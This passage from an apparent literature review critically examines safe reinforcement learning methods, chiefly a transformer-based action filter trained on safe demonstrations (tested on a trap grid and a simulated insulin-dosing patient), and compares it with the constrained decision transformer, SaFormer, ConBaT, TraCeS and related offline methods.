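The first experiment uses a five-by-five grid. The learner starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner in as few steps as possible. Two cells hold permanent traps, and a third trap cycles through three other cells, moving every three steps. An episode ends when the learner reaches the goal, enters a trap or takes 24 steps.

An expert supplied 325 different training trajectories, each 25 steps long and avoiding every trap. Only 4 reach the goal, and none of them takes an optimal route. The expert aimed to cover as many safe positions and moves as possible, because the filter blocks those missing from the data. For example, the moving trap occupies the central cell a third of the time. If the expert had never entered that cell, the filter would have blocked it even when it was safe, which might have cut off the best route.

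Fiorino first tested the filter without a learner, using an agent that chose at random among the permitted actions. Over 50,000 trajectories and 798,051 steps, the agent never entered a trap. Fiorino then added REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high total reward follows them. The agent trained for 2,000 episodes, or 35,215 steps, again without entering a trap, and learned to reach the goal in 8 steps, the optimal number. With the same algorithm trained only on the 325 recorded trajectories, the agent took 17 steps.

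Zero failures in almost 800,000 steps is convincing evidence that the filter works on this grid, but the grid is very small. Fiorino correctly describes the dataset as extremely small compared with the number of possible safe trajectories, but danger here depends only on position and time. About 22 cells are safe at any moment, which makes roughly 550 combinations of safe cell and time step, and the recordings contain 8,125 positions. The data must therefore cover many combinations several times, though Fiorino did find gaps. The optimal route includes a step east from a particular cell at step 5, which an offline learner cannot discover if the recordings contain only a pause there. The filtered learner did find the 8-step route, so the filter was apparently not limited to repeating recorded moves.

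The experiment gives less evidence about whether filtering reduces reward. The goal is four cells across and four cells down from the start, so the minimum would be 8 steps even on an empty grid, and an agent with the right timing can avoid the traps without taking extra steps. The dissertation also reports no unfiltered run for comparison, though Fiorino writes, plausibly, that an unfiltered learner would certainly have hit traps repeatedly, potentially thousands of times.

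### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The second experiment, which is harder and more informative, simulates insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. People with the disease produce little or no insulin and need doses of it to control their blood glucose. Fiorino used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical tests of insulin treatments. The virtual patient was an adolescent, the most unstable of the simulator's 30 profiles.

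About every three minutes, the policy reads a glucose sensor and chooses one of 15 insulin rates. A full episode lasts 361 steps, or about 18 hours, and includes two meals at fixed times. Readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre count as safe. This version of the Safety Transformer takes in past doses as well as past readings, because the patient's response is partly random. It was trained on 900 trajectories in which every reading was safe.

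Fiorino trained the task policy using PPO, once with the filter and once without, and also tested the filter by choosing randomly among the permitted doses.

| Setting | Steps | Unsafe readings | Share of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter with random choices | 3,610,000 | 28,501 | 0.8% |
| PPO training with the filter | 1,083,000 | 10,152 | 0.9% |
| PPO training without the filter | 1,083,000 | 245,859 | 22.7% |

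The filter removed almost 96% of the unsafe readings during training, which is the dissertation's strongest result. It comes from one virtual patient and a single count per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The filtered PPO learner had unsafe readings slightly more often than random choice did, even though its reward penalised them.

Those penalties make the separation between safety and reward only partial. If g is the sensor reading, the reward at each step is:

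- 0.8 for g from 90 to 150
- 0.5 elsewhere in the safe range
- −2 − 0.1 × (70 − g) for g below 70
- −1 − 0.05 × (g − 180) for g above 180

A reading of 60 therefore earns −3, and a reading of 200 earns −2. The Safety Transformer never receives these numbers, but PPO does, and it learns from them to avoid the same states that the filter guards against. In effect, the experiment compares a fixed penalty plus a filter with a fixed penalty alone. This fairly measures what the filter adds during training, but it makes the finished policy harder to interpret.

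Fiorino tested the finished policy on 100 episodes with the filter switched off. Readings stayed in the safe range 99.5% of the time and between 90 and 150 for 84.9% of the time. With results this good, the patient's device would not need to run a transformer. But the filter was not the only cause, because the reward had also trained the policy to stay in range. A reward that ignored unsafe readings, such as one for using as little insulin as possible, would have given the policy no incentive to avoid them once the filter was off.

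### Whether filtering costs reward

Fiorino concludes that "safety filtering does not degrade final performance", but for the learner trained without the filter, the dissertation reports only the number of unsafe readings during training, not final performance. The figures of 99.5% and 84.9% therefore show that a filtered learner can reach a good policy, but not that it performs as well as an unfiltered one.

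Neither task is a hard test of the claim anyway. As Liu and colleagues explain, researchers call a task *tempting* if unsafe policies can earn high reward. For example, a driving task is tempting if it rewards distance covered, because driving too fast earns more. In the grid, a trap ends the episode before the learner reaches the goal. In the diabetes task, every unsafe reading earns a negative reward, and the highest reward lies in the middle of the safe range. Both filters therefore kept the learner away from states that the reward already gave it reason to avoid. The parcel robot's stairs would be a better test, because the dangerous route delivers more parcels.

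The dissertation also raises the concern that a filter built from human demonstrations may rule out solutions that no person had thought of, which reinforcement learning sometimes finds. The expert reduced this risk by covering the grid so thoroughly. Logs from an ordinary workplace would contain the routes people normally take, so a filter trained on them might block a better route that is also safe.

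Fiorino also trained PPO on the 900 diabetes trajectories alone. It kept glucose in the safe range 88.3% of the time and between 90 and 150 for 42.9% of the time. Fiorino takes this as a sign that the data contain too little information to derive an optimal policy. The test is weak because PPO is designed to learn from fresh experience generated by its current policy and is poorly suited to a fixed dataset. The Safety Transformer learned from the same 900 trajectories, and choosing randomly among the doses it permitted kept glucose in the safe range 99.2% of the time. The data evidently contained a good deal of information that offline PPO failed to extract.

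### Who supplies the safe trajectories

The method requires demonstrations from an expert who can already behave safely, but the demonstrations need not be efficient. This is an advantage over imitation learning, where the learner usually performs no better than the demonstrator. In the grid environment, most of the expert's trajectories never reached the goal, yet the learner protected by the filter trained on them found an optimal route.

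Safe behaviour can be hard to produce, however. The 900 diabetes trajectories amount to almost two years of continuous glucose control with no reading out of range, for the least stable patient in the simulator. Fiorino suggests human experts, rules or generative models as sources of safe trajectories, but does not state where these 900 came from. A controller that could produce them reliably would already solve the safety half of the problem, leaving the learner to improve the time spent between 90 and 150. If they were instead the few that happened to stay safe out of many attempts, the other attempts were unsafe, which is harmless in a simulator but would defeat the purpose with a real patient.

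Fiorino sees strong potential for training directly in the real world, without a high-fidelity simulator. But at three minutes a step, the filtered PPO run would take a real patient about six years, and the unsafe readings would add up to about three weeks. Liu and colleagues had raised this objection to filters in general, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms need so much experience that supervising all of it may be too expensive. How serious the objection is depends heavily on the application, since a robot that makes several decisions a second would take the same number of steps in days.

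Fiorino's first stated limitation is the data, since poor coverage or hidden biases can make the filter too cautious or let unsafe actions through. Transformers can also make confident errors and are hard to inspect, so an operator might not know in advance which dangerous actions the filter would approve. Neither experiment showed this problem, but both were fairly small, and Fiorino names larger state and action spaces as the crucial next test. The method has no formal guarantee. Its thresholds rest partly on theory and partly on judgement, and nobody has derived a bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state. Training a transformer also takes considerable computing power.

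### Comparison with the constrained decision transformer

CDT and the Safety Transformer both apply a transformer to recorded trajectories, but they divide the work differently.

| | Safety Transformer | CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Safe trajectories only | Trajectories with a wide range of rewards and costs |
| Labels | A judgement that the whole trajectory is safe | Reward and cost at every step |
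| What optimises reward | A separate algorithm that acts in the environment | The same network, which imitates trajectories that earned the requested return |
| Cost budget | None; the designer sets a probability threshold | The operator sets it in use and can change it without retraining |
| Safety during training | The task policy acts in the environment, so errors by the filter can cause harm | The learner takes no actions, so training causes no harm |
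| Distribution shift | Affects the filter, which meets histories that the recordings lack | Affects the whole policy |
| Computation in use | One transformer prediction per step with the filter on; the task policy can also run alone | One transformer prediction per step |

No experiment has run the two methods on the same task, so any ranking of them rests on argument. The nearest evidence is that BC-Safe, which imitates only safe trajectories, earned less reward than CDT. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the high-reward trajectories missing from its training data. That drawback does not carry over directly to the Safety Transformer, because its task policy can search for higher rewards itself.

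Fiorino calls CDT an intriguing idea but makes several criticisms of it. One is that somebody has to define the cost and encode it for the network, whereas the Safety Transformer infers what is safe from examples. This is an advantage when people know how to act safely but cannot state the rule. A nurse, for example, may handle a frail patient well without being able to say which movements are dangerous. Neither experiment demonstrates this advantage, because a simple rule defined the safe trajectories in each: "no trap" in one and "between 70 and 180 at every step" in the other. These rules are effectively cost functions and could have labelled the data for CDT just as easily.

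Another criticism is that CDT, like other offline methods, is exposed to distribution shift. Fiorino argues that the Safety Transformer avoids this problem because its task policy learns online. But the filter is trained on a fixed dataset and has to judge the histories that an exploring learner produces, so the filter is exposed to distribution shift rather than the task policy. This may be a good trade where the recordings cover the safe region well, as on the grid, because the filter only has to recognise safe actions while CDT has to choose good ones. However, an exploring learner is also more likely than a finished policy to encounter unusual situations.

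Fiorino's further objection, that transformers respond too slowly for real-time control of most dynamic systems, looks too strong. In *Guided Online Distillation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed a decision transformer at 0.31 seconds per 100 decisions on one graphics card, or about 3 milliseconds each. Their small conventional network took a tenth as long. The transformer's delay would matter for some robots, but not for a device that adjusts insulin every three minutes. The Safety Transformer has the same delay during training, when the filter has to run before every action, but avoids it afterwards if the task policy is safe enough to run alone.

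The last criticism is that CDT has not achieved zero violations, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The Safety Transformer reached zero on the grid but not in the diabetes task, where Fiorino considers absolute safety unattainable because the patient's response is partly random. It also has the advantage of stitching, which Wang and Zhou note CDT often lacks. On the grid, the learner easily outperformed its 325 demonstrations.

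CDT's main advantage is that it can use a budget. The parcel robot could average 15 parcels a shift by using its budget on the short route, but a filter trained on shifts that incurred no cost would keep it on the detour, where it would average 14. The designer could widen the definition of a safe shift, but would then have to select new data and train a new filter every time the budget changed. Adjusting τ is no substitute, because no value of τ corresponds to a given amount of cost.

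A company with ten years of records probably has some accidents in them. CDT can learn from those accidents, while the Safety Transformer would have to discard them. Because CDT learns offline, it also suits settings where even filtered exploration would be unacceptable. CDT has a much longer track record too. Several research groups have tested it on dozens of tasks, sometimes with poor results, and Ni and colleagues were still building on it in October 2026. The evidence for the Safety Transformer is two experiments in one dissertation, which lists no separate paper on the method among its publications.

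### Earlier transformers for safe learning

An earlier proposal to combine transformers with safety filters came from Shen (2024), in *Pre-controller for Safe Reinforcement Learning using Transformer with State-Action-Reward Representations*, written for a master's degree at Waseda University. The proposed "pre-controller" would screen a learner's actions much as the Safety Transformer does. Shen planned to train a transformer to associate the current situation with episodes that ended badly, and then use it to reject or modify risky actions for other algorithms.

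The models Shen actually tested were closer to CDT. They extended StARformer, a network that predicts actions from groups of states, actions and rewards. One version also received a safety score as input, while the other reduced the reward of steps that had tended to precede failure. After training on 500,000 recorded steps, each version played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

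| Model | Average reward | Collision frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original StARformer | 4.9 ± 2 | 0.4 |
| With a safety score as input | 3.5 ± 3.5 | 0.3 |
| With reward scaled by safety | 8 ± 5 | 0.1 |

The version that mixed safety into the reward did best on both measures, which counts slightly against the proposal to build a separate filter. This is weak evidence, though, because each model played only ten evaluation games, the reward ranges overlap, and the thesis does not define "collision" in a game where the goal is to hit bricks with a ball. Also, none of the models acted as a filter for a different learner.

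*ConBaT* (Control Barrier Transformer, 2023) is more similar to the Safety Transformer. It trains a transformer to predict safe robot actions from demonstrations, along with a safety critic that needs only a few safety labels. These labels give it some explicit information about danger, which the Safety Transformer lacks. When the robot is running, a short optimisation searches for actions that keep its future states inside the learned safe set.

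In Fiorino's design, the offline transformer supplies the safety and the online learner acquires the skill. Li and colleagues divided the work almost the other way round. In their method, GOLD, a decision transformer first learns the task from expert demonstrations, without any cost signal. It then guides a small network that learns online. At the start of each training episode, the frozen transformer acts for a set number of steps to bring the learner into promising states. The small network then takes over and finds out what is dangerous, learning from a single number that combines reward and cost.

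On driving scenes reconstructed from real traffic, the guidance helped the small network reach its destination 73% of the time, compared with 54% for the decision transformer and 58% for CVPO, a safe learning algorithm that started from scratch. The network's average cost of 1.15 was about the same as CVPO's 1.05.

Li and colleagues added the online stage partly because they doubted that a model could learn the safety constraints from good demonstrations alone, since recordings of competent drivers include very few collisions. Their results in a simpler simulator, where a car earns reward for driving in a circle, support this concern. The experts who produced the demonstrations met the cost requirement, but the decision transformer that imitated them had an average cost of 40.4. The small network, which trained with a cost signal, had a cost of 3.2 and earned 50% more reward than the decision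 transformer.

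## What a model can learn about danger from safe examples alone

The Safety Transformer's training data contain no failures. The network can learn from them which actions people took when nothing went wrong, but this information is only partly about danger.

### Safety mixed with habit

Suppose a network learns to predict the recorded action in each state, using safe episodes only. With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it converges to:

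P(a | s, safe) = β(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here β is the behaviour policy, and P(safe | s, a) is the chance that the episode stays safe after action a in state s if the same people keep acting as they usually do. The formula has the same form as the one for CDT, with "safe" in place of the requested reward and cost. It multiplies how safe an action is by how often people chose it.

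Suppose the parcel robot's operators reach a junction where corridor A runs beside the stairs and corridor B does not. Most of them take A out of habit.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often operators take it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the episode stays safe | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Probability among safe episodes | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.15 permits corridor A, which causes harm 10% of the time, and blocks corridor B, which never causes harm. The filter would block corridor A only if it caused harm more than 98% of the time.

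More recordings of the same kind don't help. A thousand visits to the junction leave 810 safe recordings of A and 100 of B. The same 910 recordings would exist if A had never failed and operators had tried B a thousand times with 900 accidents, so the two histories can't be told apart from the safe data.

Balanced coverage reduces the problem. If an expert takes the corridors equally often, A gets 0.47 and B gets 0.53, so both pass and B ranks higher. But the gap is narrow, and a threshold of 0.15 would block A only if it failed more than 82% of the time. Such a filter therefore works best where each action is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly harmful. Fiorino's grid meets this condition because a step into a trap always ends the episode. The expert there also deliberately varied the moves.

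Explicit safety targets can remove the influence of the expert's habits altogether if they give every safe action an equal probability, but someone has to know which actions are safe in each state. On the grid, Fiorino trained the network to match target safety distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The diabetes version used cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting recorded choices. If its labels were the recorded doses, its predictions would again reflect habit. In a state where all 15 doses are safe, the recordings might contain one dose half the time and the others equally often. Each of the other 14 would then get a probability of about 0.036, below the threshold of 0.05, and the filter would leave the learner a single dose.

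A designer could also remove the effect of habit by fitting a second model to every recording, including those that ended in accidents, to estimate β. Dividing the first model's output by the second's gives 0.99 for A and 1.10 for B. Multiplying these by the overall share of safe episodes, 0.91, gives the true figures of 0.90 and 1.00. This method requires the unsafe episodes, or at least a record of how often people tried each action.

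### Why the filter cannot report that nothing is safe

The model's outputs compare actions with each other, so they can be the same when all actions are equally safe as when all are equally dangerous. With n actions, a threshold below 1/n, as in the grid and diabetes experiments, always lets at least one action through, however dangerous the state. Raising the threshold above 1/n doesn't fix this, because when all n actions are equally safe, each gets 1/n and the filter blocks them all.

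In a state where every action leads to harm, P(safe | s) is zero and the formula above divides by zero. No safe recording passes through such a state, so the network's output there is extrapolation. Fiorino suggests that human intervention may be necessary in more complex environments when the filter leaves no action. But thresholds chosen in this way always leave at least one action, so the filter would never request intervention. To signal that no action is safe, the filter needs a separate score for each action, so that all the scores can be low at once, and some training examples that should score low.

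### Unseen actions and unseen states

As on the grid, the filter blocks any action missing from the safe recordings, whether it is missing because it causes accidents or because nobody has tried it. The filter at least errs towards caution.

The rule that "unseen means unsafe" holds for a new action in a familiar state, but not for a new state. In Fiorino's grid data, some positions have no recorded action at certain time steps, so the training loss doesn't constrain the network's output there. The network still produces five probabilities that add up to 1, and they may be highest for a dangerous action. On the grid the filter extrapolated well, probably because the trap moves in a regular cycle. In a messier environment, the designer would want a separate measure of how well the recordings cover the present situation, because the filter's probabilities don't provide one.

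### Lucky trajectories

One trip in ten along corridor A ends in harm, but the safe recordings include none of those trips, so a model fitted to them has no examples of wheels slipping. If the robot faces the same choice 20 times in a shift and always takes A, its chance of finishing the shift without harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Researchers first worked out this problem for reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game with three actions. One always pays 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1. If the recordings contain the three actions equally often, a third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 used that gamble. A model trained on them and asked for a reward of 1 will gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, and earn −0.17 on average instead of a guaranteed 1.

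Their theorem covers any outcome a designer might condition on, not only reward. A model that imitates the trajectories with a given outcome can achieve that outcome reliably only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The outcome "the episode was safe" does not meet this condition whenever luck affects safety.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that applies almost unchanged to safety filters. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and the policy takes it 90% of the time. The two actions are then equally common among successful episodes, because 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. If "success" means staying safe,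 a filter trained on safe episodes assigns each action a probability of 0.5 and permits the bad one, which causes harm nine times out of ten. Requesting a different outcome doesn't help, since the only other outcome is failure.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that imitating trajectories by their outcome shows promise in deterministic environments with high-quality recordings. Fiorino's grid fits that description fairly well, but the diabetes simulator does not. Luck in the simulator's 900 recordings is one possible reason the filter still let some unsafe readings through.

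CDT has the same problem. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the Bayes formula for several returns at once, so it covers both reward and cost. Suppose a logged shift included ten cuts past the stairs and happened to incur no cost. Its cost label is zero, so CDT trains on it as an example of how to incur none, and the relabelling step may add more copies of it. CDT's logs do contain the unlucky shifts, but those have higher cost labels, so they have little influence on what the network does when the operator requests a cost of zero. The learned cost estimates in RCDT address this more directly, because an average over everything that followed an action includes the bad outcomes.

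#### Separating skill from luck

Paster and colleagues kept the imitation approach but changed the labels in their method, ESPER. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It is trained to make the clusters useful for predicting the actions but not for helping a second network predict what the environment does next. Trajectories with the same gamble therefore tend to end up together, whether the gamble won or lost. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster and trains a decision transformer on those labels. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, the score rose from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

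For safety, the equivalent label would be the share of each cluster that stayed safe. In a dataset of only safe trajectories, that share is always 100%, so the method has no differences between clusters to learn from.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, made a different separation. They argue that a single sequence model confuses what a car controls with what it does not. They call the result optimism bias, the tendency to act as though the rest of the traffic will cooperate. Their method, the separated latent trajectory transformer (SPLT), trains one model of the car's own behaviour and another of the world's response. At each step, it combines every candidate behaviour i with every candidate future j, at most 256 pairs in all, and predicts the return R for each pair. It then picks the behaviour whose worst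 predicted future is best:

max over i of (min over j of R(i, j))

A simple driving task demonstrates the bias. A car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The vehicle ahead either brakes hard at the last moment or speeds away, with equal probability and no warning.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
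| Decision transformer, asked for the best recorded controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

When given the highest return as its target, the decision transformer crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked. A lower target prevented the crashes, but the right target was hard to guess without testing in the environment.

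SPLT's advantage shrank on harder tasks. In dense traffic in a simulated town absent from the training data, SPLT completed 96.3% of routes, against 92.0% for the decision transformer with the highest target and 96.0% with a tuned target. IQL, a conventional method that estimates future reward, completed 99.0%. Villaflor and colleagues see IQL's lead as evidence that cautious value estimates help, and they think SPLT could use them too.

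SPLT separates the policy from the world but doesn't separate safety from reward, because its world model predicts a single return that already includes the penalty for crashing. SPLT also depends on recordings of crashes or near misses. With only safe recordings, the most aggressive drivers would appear only when the vehicle ahead sped away, and the world model could easily learn that following closely makes other cars accelerate.

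### What an expert's choices reveal

Safe examples can reveal more about danger if the designer knows what the expert was trying to achieve. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints from expert demonstrations on this basis. Suppose an expert operator wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, but always takes a detour and delivers 14 when the short route would allow 20. The designer can infer from the six lost deliveries that something forbids the short route.

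The inference needs an expert who is both safe and good at the task. It would go badly wrong with Fiorino's grid expert, most of whose trajectories never reached the goal, because an expert who wanders passes up reward everywhere, even where there is no danger.

A detour is also ambiguous when the reward is unknown. The operator might take it because the stairs are out of bounds or because a valued customer sits along the way, and recordings of one task can't show which. Recordings of several tasks help. If operators who deliver parcels, clean floors and guide visitors all avoid the same top step, a rule is a more plausible explanation than coincidence.

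If two policies each meet a budget on average cost, then choosing between them at random for each shift also meets it, whatever the reward is, because the expected cost of the mixture lies between theirs. This also works for unknown costs if the designer knows which quantities matter and the cost is a weighted sum of them. Suppose one safe operator averages 10 minutes a shift near the stairs and none at high speed, while another averages none near the stairs and 30 at high speed. Any policy that averages 5 minutes near the stairs and 15 at high speed meets the same budget, whatever the two weights are, but one that averages 10 and 30 might not.

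Safe demonstrations can certify new behaviour only if it lies between the demonstrations. They don't show whether behaviour outside that region is safe or dangerous. This guarantee also fails when the budget must be met in every episode, since an operator who meets it on average may still exceed it in some episodes.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, raise two objections to inferring constraints from experts. Expert behaviour can be hard to demonstrate in a complicated system, while a person or program can more easily recognise an unsafe pattern in a recording. Existing methods also score each state and action separately, so they can't express rules that depend on history. For these reasons, Low and Kumar train on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

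### Adding unsafe examples

Once the data include failures, a model can estimate the probability that an episode is safe given what happened in it, rather than the probability of an action given that the episode was safe. How often an action is habitually taken still affects how much evidence the model has about it, but no longer affects the quantity being estimated. The scores for different actions also need not add up to 1, so they can all be low.

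Low and Kumar's 2024 model reads a trajectory one step at a time and maintains a summary of what has happened so far. At each step t it outputs a probability pₜ, and the probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

With y = 1 for a safe trajectory and y = 0 for an unsafe one, training minimises

−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

A safe trajectory requires every pₜ to be close to 1, while an unsafe one needs only a single low value. The summary allows for *non-Markovian* rules, meaning the present state alone does not show whether the robot is breaking them. One such rule limited a simulated walker's average speed over the last 50 steps. Another forbade a vehicle from spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone.

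The model evaluates what has already happened, while a safety critic, trained alongside the task policy, estimates what an action will lead to. A Lagrange multiplier balances that estimate against reward. The policy also receives the summary. With a target of 90% of trajectories obeying the rule, this method learned safe policies with good returns on the walking and driving tasks, while an ordinary learner without the safety model got higher returns but broke the rules. Withholding the summary from the policy and the critics made the results worse on three tasks, though they were still decent on most.

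For each task, Low and Kumar collected a large dataset of about 400,000 trajectories from an unconstrained learner and labelled them with a script. The safety model classified 97% to 99% of trajectories correctly, but the unconstrained learner had already made the mistakes that a safety model is supposed to prevent, which is acceptable in a simulator. They also point out that keeping the safety model separate lets a designer update it as new unsafe patterns turn up, without always having to redesign the states of the main task.

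#### Finding the steps responsible

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, reduced the number of labels and used them to work out which steps made a trajectory unsafe. Their method, TraCeS, receives one label per trajectory or segment, "safe" or "unsafe", and knows neither the cost function nor the budget. It scores each step by how much that step changed the estimated probability of safety:

scoreₜ = P(safe | steps up to t) / P(safe | steps up to t − 1)

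If the estimate is 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49 over four steps, the scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the third step accounts for most of the drop. The product of the scores is the final estimate, 0.49, so the same loss on whole-trajectory labels can train them. Scores never exceed 1, which implies that no later action can undo an earlier violation.

The logarithms of the scores then replace the costs in PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises reward while keeping the average sum of log scores above log 0.9. Without discounting, this is stricter than requiring an average safety probability of 0.9, because a few trajectories with probabilities near zero pull the average logarithm down sharply. The published version discounts later steps, which loosens the requirement.

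Low and Kumar first trained the safety model on a public dataset to about 95% accuracy, then kept retraining it as the policy changed. They compared TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs and the true budget of 25, and with RLSF, an earlier method that learns costs from feedback but is given the budget. TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. On the eight tasks they report in most detail, it earned 79% to 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on seven and 54% more than PPO-Lagrangian on the eighth, a one-legged hopper. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on three of the eight. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task on these eight, fewer than RLSF on six of them.

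A simpler model from the same paper learned a cost for each step and a budget, and it did much worse, with an average cost of 284 on the hopper. The labels indicate only whether the total cost exceeds the budget. Adding the same amount to the total cost and the budget leaves every prediction unchanged, so different pairs fit the training data equally well.

TraCeS assigns very little blame to stretches where no cost occurred. It assigns most of the blame to the few steps just after the running total passes 25, even though the earlier violations contributed just as much to the total. This is reasonable, since the label changes at that point, but it means a designer can only partly tell from the blame which individual acts were dangerous.

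#### Learning from a few crashes

*ConBaT* needs far fewer unsafe examples because it labels states near a crash more carefully. It labels every state in a safe trajectory as safe. In a trajectory that ends in a crash, it labels only the last state as unsafe and the states well before the crash as safe. It leaves the states in between unlabelled because nobody knows when the crash became unavoidable.

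A critic C then gives each state a score, which should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Three losses train it:

- For classification, max(0, 1 − C) on safe states and max(0, 1 + C) on unsafe ones.
- For smoothness, max(0, 0.9 × C(now) − C(next)), which penalises a positive score that falls by more than 10% in one step.
- For prediction, the gap between C(next) and a second critic's forecast of it from the present state and action.

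The smoothness loss fills in the missing labels. Along a trajectory that starts safe and ends in a crash, the loss can't reach zero because the score has to change sign somewhere. Training therefore makes the score decline gradually, which gives a warning before the crash. In use, if the second critic predicts a negative score for the proposed action, the program takes one to three small optimisation steps towards a nearby action with a better predicted score. This correction works with continuous actions such as steering angles, which the Safety Transformer's list of permitted actions does not cover.

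The base model, an imitation transformer called PACT, learned from the demonstrations without a critic. On a simulated race track, it crashed in all 128 test runs without the critic and in none with it. On a harder, unfamiliar track, the version with the critic still crashed in 61.7% of runs. Imitating safe driving evidently did not teach PACT to avoid crashes. This is not a direct test of a filter like Fiorino's, however, because PACT chooses its own actions instead of ruling some out.

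Even a few crashes in the data made a difference. With a twentieth of the unsafe race-track trajectories, the crash rate had already fallen to 5.5%. In a simulated office, where a small car steers by laser scans, 21 unsafe trajectories raised the share of safe runs by 9%, and 106 were enough to beat every comparison method, including two designed for safety.

*ConBaT* also offers unusually direct evidence for keeping the safety model separate. After training the base model, the team froze it and trained only the critics on safety labels. They then relabelled driving in a straight line as unsafe and trained a new critic for the same frozen model, and the car began to weave down straight corridors. The critic can still be wrong in situations unlike its training data, and the search for a better action can get stuck, so the method does not guarantee safety. The team also obtained crash examples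 easily, by reducing the safety margin of a simulated planner or slightly disturbing its driving.

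## Offline methods that model safety first and add reward afterwards

The constrained decision transformer treats reward and cost as targets to match, and it does badly when no behaviour matches both. Several other offline methods use one component to determine which actions or plans are acceptable and another to look for reward among them. These components are separate models, but they usually learn from the same logs.

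### Proposing actions, then checking them

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a check to the output of a sequence model much like CDT. At each step, a transformer receives the cost limit, the remaining cost budget and the recent history, and predicts a range of returns for the rest of the episode. The program draws many returns from that range, and the transformer proposes an action for each. A second transformer, the critic, predicts the future cost of each action. The program discards any action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, then carries out the one left that was proposed for the highest return.

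Suppose the parcel robot has 1 unit of its cost budget left.

| Return drawn | Proposed action | Predicted future cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Cut past the stairs | 2.6 | Discarded |
| 7 | Pass the stairs on a wider line | 0.8 | Carried out |
| 6 | Take the detour | 0.0 | Within budget, but a lower return |

The transformer that generates the proposals couples safety and reward, because it predicts returns from the remaining cost. CoPDT later derived its reward target in much the same way. The critic is a safety model, since it trains only on states, actions and recorded costs.

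Like RCDT's cost estimates, the critic averages over lucky and unlucky shifts. But its average is for shifts that continue as the logged operators would run them, and SaFormer may act differently. Unlike the Safety Transformer's filter, the critic can reject every proposal. The published algorithm then draws new proposals until one passes, and it has no fallback for states where none can pass.

The SaFormer experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of logs that recorded no safety costs, and defined cost afterwards as the total torque at a simulated robot's joints. They covered three robots at three cost limits each, using logs that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. SaFormer met all nine limits with the critic but exceeded six without it. Adding the critic reduced a running robot's reward from 11,442 to 9,122 at the tightest limit. It raised a walking robot's reward from 3,990 to 4,480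 at the loosest limit, probably because SaFormer also picks the most ambitious proposal that passes the critic's check.

Only the critic changed in this test, so it is good evidence that a separate safety model can help a coupled one. However, torque is a mild hazard that accumulates at every step, so the critic did not have to foresee any sudden accident. Even without the critic, the running robot exceeded its tightest torque limit by only about 2%. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare SaFormer with CDT.

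### Restricting the choices before looking for reward

A designer can also build the restriction into the model that produces the actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a conditional variational autoencoder. In this pair of networks, an encoder turns each logged action into a short numerical code, and a decoder turns the code and the state back into an action. Training pulls the codes towards a bell curve centred on zero, so codes near zero produce the most typical actions.

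To make "typical" mean "safe", the team give each logged action the weight

exp(λ × (V(s) − Q(s, a)))

V(s) is the estimated future cost from state s, Q(s, a) is the estimated future cost after taking action a in that state, and λ is a setting. If λ is 1 and V(s) is 2, an action with a Q(s, a) of 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5, and one with a Q(s, a) of 4 gets about 0.14. The first action therefore counts about 33 times as much in the decoder's training.

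The team then train another encoder to choose codes that lead to high reward, keeping the decoder fixed and restricting the codes to a narrow range around zero. They call the resulting policy LSPC-O. A more cautious policy, LSPC-S, draws codes at random from the restricted range without optimising for reward.

The weights reduce a dangerous action's influence but never remove it, and how often an action appears in the data still matters, as it does for a filter trained on recorded actions. LSPC also doesn't take a cost budget as input. It is trained to keep cost low, and the designer can only widen or narrow the range of codes.

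Koirala and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed the budget:

2C / (1 − γ)² × (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

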